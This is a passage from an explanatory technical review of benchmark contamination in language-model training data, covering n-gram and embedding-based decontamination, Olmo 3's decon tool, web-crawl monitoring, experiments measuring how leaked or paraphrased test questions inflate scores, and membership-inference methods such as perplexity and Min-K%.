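3. A dataset is contaminated if its prompts overlap with more than 2% of the questions in any benchmark.

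Suppose a test question has 20 tokens, and the training data contains a copy with one or two tokens changed.

| Tokens changed | Unbroken runs that remain | Tokens matched using 8-grams | Any 13-gram left? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 of 20 | Yes |
| Token 10 | 9 and 10 | 19 of 20 | No |
| Tokens 7 and 14 | 6, 6 and 6 | 0 of 20 | No |

Changing token 10 of a 20-token text leaves a run on either side long enough to contain an 8-gram, so 95% of the tokens count as matched. Changing tokens 7 and 14 instead leaves no run that long, so the match drops to zero even though 18 of the 20 tokens are the same. A search for 13-grams misses both edited copies.

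Changing every $n$-th token in a question breaks all its n-grams, so $\lfloor L/n \rfloor$ changes are enough to hide a question of $L$ tokens from an n-gram search. Short questions are much easier to miss because they need fewer changes. With 8-grams, a 20-token question needs two and a 100-token question needs twelve.

Arithmetic problems are especially easy to miss because the numbers break up the text. The earlier problem about a baker selling rolls has 17 words. Changing its three numbers leaves an unbroken run of at most five words, which is too short for the 8-gram rule to detect. Lambert and colleagues found maths problems that differed from test questions only in their numbers, but those problems must have had longer runs of text between the numbers.

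### Choosing the length and the threshold

Shorter runs catch more edited copies but also produce more false matches. With 6-grams, the last copy in the table would match on 18 of its 20 tokens. But "which of the following is true" is also a 6-gram, and it occurs in many unrelated exam questions. Requiring half the question to match removes most of these false matches, since a stock phrase seldom makes up half of a long question.

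Even 13-grams can match by coincidence. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a Microsoft model, gives the example "a true true b false false c true false d false true", which is just a list of answer options. The developers collected 13-grams common in Wikipedia and the training data, and tried not to remove text for containing them. They also counted matching 7-grams to catch overlap that the 13-grams missed.

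Very short questions cause a different kind of false alarm. "Where do you buy vegetables?" is a question in a common-sense benchmark, and Xu and colleagues found the same words in unrelated dialogue. When they had a language model sort their dirty matches, it judged only 1% to 3% to be false alarms, depending on the body of text. That rate doesn't measure how many copies the search missed, and because the search is exact, even a changed capital letter breaks a run of matching text.

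*A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) describes current practice as largely trial and error, with strict filters discarding useful training data and lenient ones leaving scores inflated. No filter setting avoids both problems.

### Why many searches cover only the questions

Lambert and colleagues compared test questions with training prompts, not responses. Developers often have a language model write new responses to old prompts, so the wording of a response is weak evidence of where the record came from. Xu and colleagues also search for questions rather than answers, because an answer may be a single number or option. The answer to the baker problem, for example, is 34, which appears in a great many unrelated documents.

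Searching only the prompts will miss any test question that appears in a response. For example, a chatbot asked for practice problems might produce one from GSM8K. This matters because instruction tuning usually trains the model only on the responses, which the search doesn't cover.

### What the searches found in instruction data

Lambert and colleagues found substantial overlap in several popular public datasets. The table gives some of the largest cases.

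| Training dataset | Benchmark | Share of test questions that overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Evol CodeAlpaca | HumanEval | 70.7% |
| LMSys Chat 1M | AlpacaEval | 46.5% |
| Daring-Anteater | MATH | 30.7% |
| ShareGPT | AlpacaEval | 19.2% |
| Open Assistant 2 | AlpacaEval | 18.3% |
| NuminaMath-TIR | MATH | 18.2% |
| LMSys Chat 1M | HumanEval | 17.7% |
| LMSys Chat 1M | MMLU | 10.3% |
| LMSys Chat 1M | GSM8K | 8.9% |

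LMSys Chat 1M and ShareGPT are collections of real chatbot conversations. Lambert and colleagues warn that such collections are likely to overlap with benchmarks, presumably because people paste test questions into chatbots.

The share of a benchmark that overlaps can be very different from the share of the training data involved. Evol CodeAlpaca overlapped with 70.7% of HumanEval (116 of 164 problems), but removing the overlap took out only a few per cent of the training set. Lambert and colleagues removed 11.3% of the records, or about 8,200, from NuminaMath-TIR, a set of worked maths solutions. About 910 of the 5,000 MATH questions overlapped, so they removed roughly nine records for each overlapping question. Many of those records were probably variants of the same problem rather than exact copies.

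These results also limit how much of ShareGPT's 12.5-point gain on GSM8K in the 2023 Tülu experiment could come from copied test questions. Lambert and colleagues list every overlap above 5%, and ShareGPT's overlap with GSM8K is not on the list. Copied questions could therefore directly account for at most about 5 points of the gain, unless the search missed reworded ones.

Task collections can also contain test questions. Ettinger and colleagues checked the data for the late phase of Olmo 3's base training and found that much of the contamination came from existing datasets such as FLAN. Many of the matches were complete validation or test sets, with template text inserted between the original fields. FLAN can include validation questions from DROP, a reading benchmark whose official test set is hidden, and researchers often report scores on these validation questions. A model trained on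 FLAN may therefore be scored on DROP questions that were in its training data.

### What a drop after removal shows

Lambert and colleagues dropped any dataset contaminated with an unseen benchmark. They dropped a dataset contaminated with a development benchmark only if doing so did not significantly hurt the model. Otherwise, they removed the matching records and kept the rest.

This kept useful datasets such as NuminaMath-TIR in the mixture, but it protected the development benchmarks less well. Any paraphrases that the search missed stayed in the data, and datasets that raised the scores were more likely to be kept. Under the 2% allowance, a dataset could also overlap with up to 26 of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions and still count as clean. These are further reasons to give more weight to the results on the unseen benchmarks.

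Several rounds of decontamination only slightly lowered the Tülu 3 mixture's performance. Such a drop can overstate how much of the score came from memorised answers, because removing test questions also removes practice. Suppose that removing 8,000 contaminated maths records lowers a score from 60 to 57, while removing 8,000 clean records of the same kind lowers it from 60 to 58. Then only one of the three points lost in the first case is due to contamination.

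Palavalli and colleagues made a similar comparison with GPT-2 Large. They trained one copy on test examples and another on the same number of other examples from the same dataset, then fine-tuned both on the training set. The two copies often did about equally well. Without a comparison like this, a drop in score after decontamination is an unreliable measure of memorisation. GPT-2 Large is a small model from 2019, though, and larger models may memorise more.

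Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on two versions of its late-phase data, one decontaminated and one not. Removing the contamination substantially lowered scores on DROP, on the reading benchmark SQuAD and on a version of MATH. But they removed every part of each benchmark, including more than 60,000 DROP training examples, so the model also lost a lot of legitimate training data.

On GSM8K, by contrast, the model scored higher when trained without the leaked data, even though the whole benchmark had leaked. The developers of Marin, another open model, had seen the same effect and attributed it to the leaked copies being formatted differently from the evaluation questions. A score that holds up after decontamination therefore does not prove that the original data was clean.

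### Searching by meaning

To find paraphrases, developers can use an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two lists $a$ and $b$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction. A search retrieves the training records closest to each test question, and a strong language model then judges whether any of them rephrases the question. Palavalli and colleagues credit this two-stage method to a 2023 paper by Shuo Yang and colleagues, and give GPT-4 as an example of the judge.

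The first stage reduces the number of pairs that a language model has to read in the second. Pairing 5,000 test questions with all 939,344 prompts in the Tülu 3 mixture would give 4.7 billion pairs, which is far too many. Keeping only the five closest prompts for each question leaves 25,000 pairs.

The judge is needed because similarity alone does not reliably identify duplicates. When Lambert and colleagues tried embeddings, they found it hard to tell real paraphrases from texts that were merely of the same kind. For example, a different problem about a baker selling rolls might have an embedding closer to the original's than the same problem rewritten about apples. They got more useful results from n-grams. This is a good argument against using embeddings alone, but a weaker one against using embeddings followed by a judge, which they do not report trying. A judge would still need a definition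 of a duplicate, which researchers disagree on.

Some developers combine the methods. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a search for exact copies, then for 8-gram matches covering more than half of a sample, and then for pairs whose embeddings have a cosine similarity between 0.75 and 0.95. The developers ignored pairs above 0.95 because they expected exact matching to have caught them. But the 20-token question with two changed tokens is not an exact copy and shares no 8-gram with the original, and its cosine similarity could easily be above 0.95, in which case all three checks would miss it.

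According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, embedding methods also take too much compute to be practical on large datasets, which helps to explain why n-grams remain the usual choice. That compute is easier to justify for an instruction-tuning mixture, which is much smaller than a pre-training corpus.

### How Olmo 3's developers did it

For Olmo 3's instruction-tuning data and the later stages, Ettinger and colleagues kept Tülu 3's 8-grams and 50% threshold but made two changes to reduce false alarms. They ignored stock phrases, which they identified by inspecting the matches for each task. In maths data, they also ignored n-grams made up mostly of single characters, since short runs of symbols recur in unrelated problems.

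For the late phase of base training, they built a new tool called decon. They concentrated on this phase because earlier research suggested that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. The tool checks n-grams at regular intervals in each training document against an index of the test questions. When it finds a match, it searches outwards in both directions, tolerating some gaps, and calculates a weighted overlap:

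$$O = \frac{\text{total weight of the n-grams that the two texts share}}{\text{total weight of the n-grams in the test question}}$$

Rare n-grams have more weight than common ones. Suppose a question has three n-grams, two common ones with a weight of 1 each and a rare one with a weight of 5. A document that shares only the two common ones has an overlap of 2/7, or 29%. A document that shares only the rare one has an overlap of 5/7, or 71%. This weighting reduces the problem of stock phrases without anyone having to list them.

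The tool scores the question, the answer and any reading passage separately. By default, the question counts for 70% of the total, the answer for 20% and the passage for 10%. A matching passage is weak evidence because it may come from the same public source as the benchmark, such as an encyclopaedia article. A matching answer near a partly matching question is stronger evidence and helps catch edited questions.

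The first version of decon failed to remove SQuAD because of a data preparation error and handled DROP incorrectly. Ettinger and colleagues found and fixed both problems, but a less careful team could have unknowingly reported contaminated data as clean. Even the final process missed some overlap, since Spiesberger and colleagues later found ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's training data.

### Searching the public web

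All these methods require access to the training data, which most companies keep private. Outsiders can still search the public web text that such data often comes from. Xu and colleagues indexed 46 terabytes of this text. Their index is based on a list of every position in the text, sorted by the words that follow, so software can find a phrase much as a reader finds a word in a dictionary. Compression reduces the index to 44% of the size of the text, and counting how often a phrase occurs takes seconds.

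In DCLM-baseline, a large web dataset for training language models, 83% of the dirty matches contained both the question and its correct answer in the benchmark's format. Another 11% contained the question without the answer. Some copies came from online quizzes, and others from papers and blogs that quoted a benchmark question as an example.

The same researchers run a public website, the *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, which reports the share of dirty questions in successive snapshots of Common Crawl, a free archive of the web. Anyone can submit a new benchmark for checking.

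| Benchmark | DCLM-baseline | Crawl 2025-18 | Crawl 2025-21 | Crawl 2025-26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 28.4% | 11.5% | 11.7% | 9.2% |
| GSM8K | 0.4% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 7.3% |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 0.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 13.3% |
| HumanEval | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Within three snapshots, GSM8K contamination rose from almost none to three-quarters of the test set, then fell most of the way back. The sudden change suggests that one crawl picked up a few pages containing most of the test set. Developers using different snapshots from the same year could therefore have very different amounts of GSM8K in their raw data.

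A benchmark that is rare on the web can still be common in instruction-tuning data. HumanEval appears almost uncontaminated in every web snapshot, but 116 of its 164 problems overlapped with a single public instruction dataset.

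## How much do copied or paraphrased test questions raise scores?

Leaked test questions can raise a score by anywhere from almost nothing to more than 70 points, depending mainly on how often the model saw them and how much other training followed. Researchers measure the effect by leaking test questions on purpose and comparing the model's score with that of a model trained the same way without the leak, because searching for overlap does not show how much the score rose. In these experiments, a few copies early in a long training run added about 2 to 4 points. Leaks in fine-tuning data, where they make up a much larger share of the text, typically added 10 to 25 points, and paraphrases often had nearly as much effect as exact copies.

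### Five copies near the start of a long run

Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, continued pre-training four small base models, each on 25 billion tokens of web text, code and maths. Two were Qwen2.5 models and two were Gemma 3 models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters. They trained each model twice, once with five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test sets mixed into the first 2 billion tokens and once without them.

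The contaminated models' scores jumped when the test questions appeared in their training data, especially on MBPP. But over the remaining 23 billion tokens of training, their lead over the clean models shrank to almost nothing. A test at that point would have made the leak look harmless.

Kocyigit and Yildirim then tuned both versions on the benchmarks' official training sets, which contained no test questions. Some runs used supervised fine-tuning, and others used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes sixteen answers to each question and learns from those that earn the highest rewards. After either kind of tuning, the contaminated models were ahead again, usually by more than 2 points and at most by about 4. The one exception was the smallest Qwen model after supervised tuning on GSM8K.

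The lead probably vanished because training on new text gradually changed the parameters that stored the leaked answers, until the model no longer produced them. Its return after tuning on the official training questions suggests that the parameters still held some of that information. Those questions have the same style and format as the leaked ones, so tuning on them may be enough to make the leaked answers usable again. Tuning alone cannot explain the lead, since the clean models were tuned the same way.

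No single gap of this size is convincing, but almost all the gaps are in the same direction, which is better evidence. For two models scoring about 60% on GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, Kocyigit and Yildirim's formula gives a 95% interval of about 3.7 points either side of their difference. That interval leaves out the variation between training runs.

### Separating the leak from real improvement

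Test questions are also good practice, so a contaminated model may have become better at maths in general. To check, Kocyigit and Yildirim used two control benchmarks that they had not leaked. For maths they chose GSM-Plus, which consists of edited GSM8K questions, and for programming they chose HumanEval. They then calculated a difference in differences:

$$d = (G_{\text{leak}} - G_{\text{clean}}) - (P_{\text{leak}} - P_{\text{clean}})$$

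Here $G$ is a model's score on GSM8K and $P$ is its score on GSM-Plus. The first bracket is the contaminated model's lead on the leaked test, and the second is its lead on the control. The difference, $d$, is the part of the lead that does not carry over to the control. The scores in this example are made up.

| Stage | GSM8K, clean | GSM8K, leaked | GSM-Plus, clean | GSM-Plus, leaked | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
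| After supervised tuning | 60 | 64 | 42 | 42.5 | 3.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 62 | 65 | 44 | 46 | 1 |

After supervised tuning, the contaminated model leads by 4 points on GSM8K and by 0.5 points on the control, so $d = 4 - 0.5 = 3.5$. After reinforcement learning, it leads by 3 points on GSM8K and by 2 points on the control, so $d = 3 - 2 = 1$.

Supervised tuning widened the contaminated models' lead on GSM8K and MBPP but not on the controls. Reinforcement learning widened it on the controls too, though by less than on GSM8K and MBPP. One possible reason is that supervised tuning trains a model to reproduce a given solution token by token, which is close to reciting a leaked one, while reinforcement learning rewards any solution that reaches the right answer. A model that has seen good worked solutions may make more correct attempts at the start of reinforcement learning, and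 so have more to learn from. Kocyigit and Yildirim themselves suspect that the leaked questions helped because they were high-quality data in exactly the format of the test prompt. They did not test either explanation.

GSM-Plus is not a fully independent control, because a model that has memorised a GSM8K question may be more likely to solve the edited version. HumanEval is a more independent control, and it showed the same pattern. The score on the leaked test can still be inflated when $d$ is small. In the second row of the example, the contaminated model scores 3 points more on GSM8K than it would have without the leak.

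For the maths benchmarks, $d$ grew with model size after supervised tuning and shrank after reinforcement learning, sometimes to below zero. Each family had only two sizes, so this is weak evidence of a trend.

### From one copy to thousands

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, varied the number of copies much more widely. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters from scratch, on 20 tokens of text per parameter. They mixed 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, with its solutions, into that text. Models trained on 10 copies or fewer scored about as badly as models trained on none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped close to the maximum.

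These doses are very large for such short training runs. The MATH test set has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies make up 2% of the largest model's training text and about 20% of the smallest model's. They would make up about 0.002% of the text in Olmo 3's longest run, which used 5.9 trillion tokens.

One copy already had a large effect on the loss, which measures how well the model predicts the official solutions. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the curve

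$$L = E + kC^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is the computation used in training and $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. With a single copy of the test set, almost all their models reached a lower loss than the $E$ they had estimated for clean training. In that sense, one leaked copy was worth more than any amount of extra clean training. This depends on extending a curve from very small models to infinity, though, and the lower loss hardly affected the scores. A model can predict each token of a solution somewhat better and still fail to write the whole solution correctly.

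The gains also disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the test problems or changed their numbers. Every model they tested on these versions scored 0.04% or less. The models had only memorised the text. But models this small cannot solve MATH problems anyway, so the result does not show what a more capable model would learn from leaked test problems.

### Why the same leak can matter or not

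Schaeffer and colleagues also trained models on up to 16 times as much new text without adding more copies of the test. The extra text lowered the test loss of clean models. It raised the loss of heavily contaminated ones because the leaked text became a smaller share of their training data. This increase first appeared at 32 copies of the test for the 34-million-parameter model and at one copy for the 93-million-parameter model.

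In *How Much Can We Forget About Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found similar forgetting in models of up to 1.6 billion parameters. Even the effect of seeing a test question 144 times could disappear once the training data exceeded five times the "Chinchilla" guideline, which is roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Many modern models are trained on more data than that.

In an earlier paper, *The Contamination Paradox* (2025), Schaeffer and several of the same colleagues explain why a leak can raise scores a lot in one study and hardly at all in another. How much of a test a model memorises depends on its number of parameters and on how much memorising the test would lower its training loss. Memorising lowers the loss a lot in a short training run with many copies of the test, but hardly at all in a very long run with a few copies.

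By this reasoning, leaks in instruction-tuning data should be especially harmful. One copy of the MATH test set would make up 0.07% of the 2 billion tokens that OPT-IML used for instruction tuning, about 3,000 times its share of Olmo 3's pre-training data. The model also trains much less after seeing the leaked questions, so it has less opportunity to forget them.

Tuning on clean data can lower the score of a heavily contaminated model. When Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned models on the official MATH training set, test loss fell for models previously trained on fewer than 10 copies of the test and rose for those trained on more. On test problems with changed numbers, the same tuning lowered the loss in 14 of 17 cases. So the contaminated models learned something useful but also forgot the leaked solutions, and the forgetting had the larger effect on the original test.

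Kocyigit and Yildirim's results may look opposite to Schaeffer and colleagues' because they used only five copies and their contaminated models had lost most of their advantage before tuning began. They also compared those models with clean ones, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues compared each model with itself before tuning.

### Temperature and length

Randomness in a model's word choice also easily disrupts a memorised solution. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable next token, and at 1 it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of Schaeffer and colleagues' lightly contaminated models, but cut the scores of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40.

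Accuracy fell more on longer solutions. With 316 copies of the test, the same change in temperature removed about 45% of the largest model's accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens and nearly all of it on solutions of 400 tokens.

Suppose a model has a 99% chance of continuing a memorised solution correctly at each token. It will reproduce 100 tokens without error about 37% of the time ($0.99^{100}$), but 400 tokens only 2% of the time. A model that can solve the problem may still reach the answer after departing from the memorised wording, whereas a model that is only reciting has no other way to reach it.

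More generally, if $L_t$ is the loss on the $t$-th token, the chance of reciting all $T$ tokens of a solution at temperature 1 is

$$P(T) = \exp\left(-\sum_{t=1}^{T} L_t\right)$$

Schaeffer and colleagues found that $L_t$ usually falls through a solution, roughly as $E + At^{-\alpha}$, where $E$ now stands for the loss that remains late in a long solution. If $E$ is clearly above zero, the total loss keeps growing with each token, and the chance of success shrinks exponentially with length. If $E$ is close to zero and $\alpha$ is greater than 1, the total levels off, and the model can recite even very long solutions. More copies of the test bring a model closer to this second case, while a higher temperature has the opposite effect.

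Because the effect depends on many conditions, no fixed adjustment can correct a contaminated score. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) proposes that developers deliberately add a known set of test questions to the training data and use the model's behaviour on them to estimate the correction. In simulations, even simple corrections with two fitted parameters removed much of the error. However, the simulations covered only exact copies of test questions, and the method needs the developer's cooperation.

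### Training on paraphrases

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) were the first to show clearly that paraphrased test questions can raise scores almost as much as copies (*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*). They had a language model reword each test question repeatedly until an overlap search no longer found a match. In one GSM8K question, Janet's ducks "lay" 16 eggs a day and she eats three for breakfast. In the reworded version, which has the same numbers and answer, the ducks "produce" 16 eggs and she eats three for her "morning meal".

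They then fine-tuned models with 13 billion parameters on the reworded tests, using Llama 2 for MMLU and GSM8K and CodeLlama for HumanEval.

| Test | Before | After exact copies | After paraphrases | After translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 54.8 | 100 | 85.9 | 80.9 (Chinese) |
| GSM8K | 28.7 | 100 | 95.3 | not tested |
| HumanEval | 36.0 | 100 | 81.1 | 48.2 (the language C) |

The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 gained even more on GSM8K, rising from 14.6 to 86.7. For comparison, GPT-4 scored 67.0 on HumanEval at the time.

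These scores show how much paraphrased test questions can inflate results, rather than their typical effect. Yang and colleagues trained only on the reworded tests, with 16 passes over the data for MMLU. In a real mixture, a few leaked questions would be scattered among hundreds of thousands of other records.

### How far a leak carries to new wording

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, tested the reverse case, in which a model is trained on the original questions and then tested on unseen paraphrases. They fine-tuned each of four small instruction-tuned models for three passes on 1,000 records, including 100 GSM8K test questions, and repeated each run with four random seeds. They kept another 100 test questions out of the training data for comparison.

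The comparison was necessary because the fine-tuning lowered general performance. In one run, a Qwen model lost nine points on the questions that had not leaked. Opoku and Banahene therefore subtracted the change on those questions from the change on the leaked ones, which is another difference in differences. The table shows the results in points.

| Model | Leaked wording | New paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
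| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.3 | 15.4 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 12.5 | 4.0 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 46.0 | 36.1 |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 18.0 | 21.3 |
| Average | 25.2 | 19.2 |

About three quarters of the average gain carried over to the paraphrases, with a 95% interval from 50% to 113%. OLMo's gains are partly misleading. In one run, its score fell by 34 points on the questions that had not leaked, and much of its apparent gain came from avoiding that drop on the leaked ones.

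This is very different from the collapse that Schaeffer and colleagues saw on reworded problems. Their models had at most 344 million parameters and could not do competition maths. The models in *CleanScore* could already solve many grade-school problems, so they may have learned something about each question beyond its wording. The paraphrases also kept every number and answer, which makes them easy to match to the originals.

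When Opoku and Banahene first leaked questions from ARC, a multiple-choice science test, the model's accuracy on those questions fell by 18 points. The leaked records gave the letter of the correct option, but the model was scored by cloze evaluation, which uses the text of the options. Leaking the text of the correct option instead raised accuracy by 49 points on the original questions and by 51 on versions with a reworded question and the same options. Rewording the options as well reduced the gain to 24 points. This supports the explanation Marin's developers gave for their GSM8K result, that a leak in the wrong format may not help a model and can even hurt it.

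Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, reanalysed results from 74 versions of Llama 2 that other researchers had fine-tuned with known leaks from four benchmarks. For each version, they subtracted its score on paraphrased questions from its score on the originals, then subtracted the same gap for a clean base model. This measures only the part of a score gain that does not carry over to paraphrases.

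| Fine-tuning data | Gap in points |
|---|---|
| Official training set only | −1.2 |
| Test set, one pass | 6.2 |
| Test set, low learning rate | 11.4 |
| Test set, default settings | 18.7 |
| Test set, high learning rate | 22.6 |
| Paraphrased test set | −9.1 |

The gap grew with the strength of the leak and was close to zero after legitimate training, although only two models had that training. It was negative after training on paraphrases, because those models had learned the paraphrased wording. A model with a small gap may therefore still be contaminated. In Opoku and Banahene's experiment, the leak raised scores by 25 points, but the average gap was only 6.

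### Duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

All these researchers chose how much test data to leak. Spiesberger and colleagues instead looked for semantic duplicates of test questions in a real model's training data, then tested their effect. They searched a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pre-training data and all the data for the later stages of its Instruct version, using embeddings to find candidates and a language model to judge them.

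They found at least one duplicate for every MBPP exercise and for 76% of the problems in a test set from CodeForces, a competitive programming site. When they ran these duplicates through several developers' decontamination filters, no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. Together, the filters removed 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and under 1% of the MBPP ones.

False matches explain little of this. Spiesberger and colleagues checked 190 pairs by hand and found that the judge had accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates. With hundreds of candidates per question, even that rate could produce a false match for nearly every question, so they had a stronger model check the matches. The closest candidate was also a duplicate for about 90% of MBPP exercises, far more than a 5.5% error rate could produce.

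The definition of a duplicate matters more, because many of the classified duplicates (63% for CodeForces and 43% for MBPP) posed a different problem that the same algorithm solves. For example, the task in one MBPP exercise is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string, and the task in its duplicate is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. Someone who has solved the second still has to notice that counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1 turns the first into the same problem. Only 10% of the classified CodeForces duplicates and 19% of the MBPP ones were paraphrases in the same language.

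Spiesberger and colleagues also found that at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic-grid puzzles, appeared word for word in the reinforcement-learning data for Olmo 3 Instruct. Olmo 3's developers have since fixed this error. The model's ZebraLogic score was 18% after instruction tuning, 28.4% after preference tuning and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues found no copies in the preference data, so they attribute the first increase to better reasoning and think the leak probably caused the second. If they are right, leaking half the test added at most 4.5 points, much less than the fine-tuning experiments would lead us to expect.

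### Training on half of a benchmark

To measure the effect of duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 Instruct on exact copies or semantic duplicates of one half, then tested it on the original questions from both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote worked solutions for the training examples. The researchers used the murder mysteries from MuSR, in which the model reads a long story and decides which of two suspects is guilty.

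Each benchmark also had a control: TrueDetective (another set of mysteries) for MuSR, ARC for ZebraLogic, and HumanEval for MBPP. As a further comparison, they fine-tuned the model on examples from Olmo 3's own data that were close in meaning to the test questions but not duplicates.

| Fine-tuning data | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MuSR** | | | |
| None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
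| Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| Semantic duplicates | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| Similar examples | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| **ZebraLogic** | | | |
| None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| Paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| Paraphrases with new categories and clue order | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| Similar examples | – | 22.9 | not tested |
| **MBPP** | | | |
| None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
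| Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| Similar examples | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

The model improved by about 21 points on both halves of MuSR, whether it trained on exact copies of the questions or on stories with many of the facts changed. Its score on TrueDetective hardly changed. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, meaning that training on some questions from a benchmark helps with the others but not with related benchmarks.

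The gains were equal on both halves, so memorised answers are an unlikely explanation. The same program generated all the mysteries, each with suspects who have a means, a motive and an opportunity, so a worked solution to one shows how to approach the rest. Part of the gain came from learning the method of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 91.6% on these mysteries. When the weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrote the solutions, the fine-tuned model reached only about 82%.

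This looks much like training on the test task, and training on new mysteries that duplicate nothing in the test might help just as much. The "similar examples" do not rule this out, because Olmo 3's data contained nothing resembling a MuSR mystery and even the closest examples were poor practice for one.

The evidence that the gains do not extend beyond the benchmark is weaker. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing would give about 24%. A test that hard might not show a real improvement in solving mysteries. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend a control on which the model scores well above chance, and TrueDetective does not meet that standard. The control for ZebraLogic, ARC, is also poor because it tests science knowledge rather than logic puzzles.

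The MBPP results do not fit the pattern. Semantic duplicates of MBPP exercises raised the HumanEval score by nearly 12 points, more than they raised the score on either half of MBPP. The duplicates included several different solutions to each exercise, with a comment explaining each line, so they may have taught the model to program better in general. The effect of exact copies looked more like memorisation, with gains of 17 points on the seen half and 2 on the unseen half. However, each half had only about 210 exercises, so the 7-point gain from semantic duplicates on the unseen half could be due to chance.

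The ZebraLogic results are the hardest to interpret, because about half of the test was already in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data, so many of the "unseen" puzzles were not new to the model. Semantic duplicates barely raised scores, and the most heavily altered ones lowered them by almost 9 points.

### A more realistic dose

Spiesberger and colleagues also tried to match the rate at which duplicates occur naturally. For MBPP, about 40% of the closest 0.1% of training examples were duplicates, or 4 in every 10,000 examples for each test question. To apply this rate to MuSR, they took 10,000 ordinary instruction-tuning records and replaced 500 of them with four duplicates of each of 125 mysteries. They then fine-tuned three base models for ten passes and tested them on the other 125 mysteries, which they had not duplicated.

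| Base model | Before | Clean data | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 49.8 | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.2 | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Training on semantic duplicates raised scores by 10 to 11 points compared with training on clean data. *Soft contamination*, an earlier summary on one author's website, gave a higher estimate of 13 to 19 points on unseen questions.

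The Olmo 3 result is the least certain. After five passes, the model trained on duplicates was no better on the unseen mysteries than the one trained on clean data. A gap appeared later, partly because the clean model's score fell from 57.4 to 51.0, about what guessing between two suspects would give. The Qwen results are stronger because the gap was already present after five passes and was much less likely to be due to chance. The contaminated Qwen3 model also improved modestly on TrueDetective, so its gain may not have been limited to MuSR.

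The number of duplicates per mystery was realistic for an MBPP exercise but not for MuSR. Basic programming exercises are very common in training data, but Spiesberger and colleagues found no natural duplicates of MuSR. Duplicating 125 mysteries at once also made murder mysteries 5% of the mixture, more than FLAN's share of Olmo 3's instruct mixture. The gain of 10 to 11 points is therefore a better guide for a benchmark whose problem type is common in the training data than for an unusual one like MuSR.

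## Can contamination be detected without access to the training data?

Outsiders can sometimes prove that a model trained on test questions, but not that it didn't. The best evidence is a model writing out test questions that were not in its prompt. Statistical methods look for subtler signs, such as the model assigning unusually high probabilities to the words of a text. On realistic instruction-tuning data, the best of these methods can tell whether a model trained on a particular question only slightly better than guessing would. Combining many questions helps, but most methods that do so also need similar questions that were certainly not in the training data.

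### How probable the model finds a text

Membership inference means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. Most methods use the probability that the model gives each token of the text. The simplest measure is perplexity:

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th of the text's $N$ tokens. Training lowers perplexity on the training texts, so a low value is a sign that the model was trained on the text. But a text full of stock phrases also has low perplexity, whether or not it was in the training data.

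Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, looked only at the most surprising tokens. They expected an unseen text to contain a few words that the model finds very improbable, and a training text to contain fewer. Their score, Min-K%, is the average log-probability of the $k$% least probable tokens:

$$\text{Min-K\%}(x) = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{x_i \in \text{lowest } k\%} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

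where $E$ is the number of tokens in that group. They set $k$ to 20 after trying several values.

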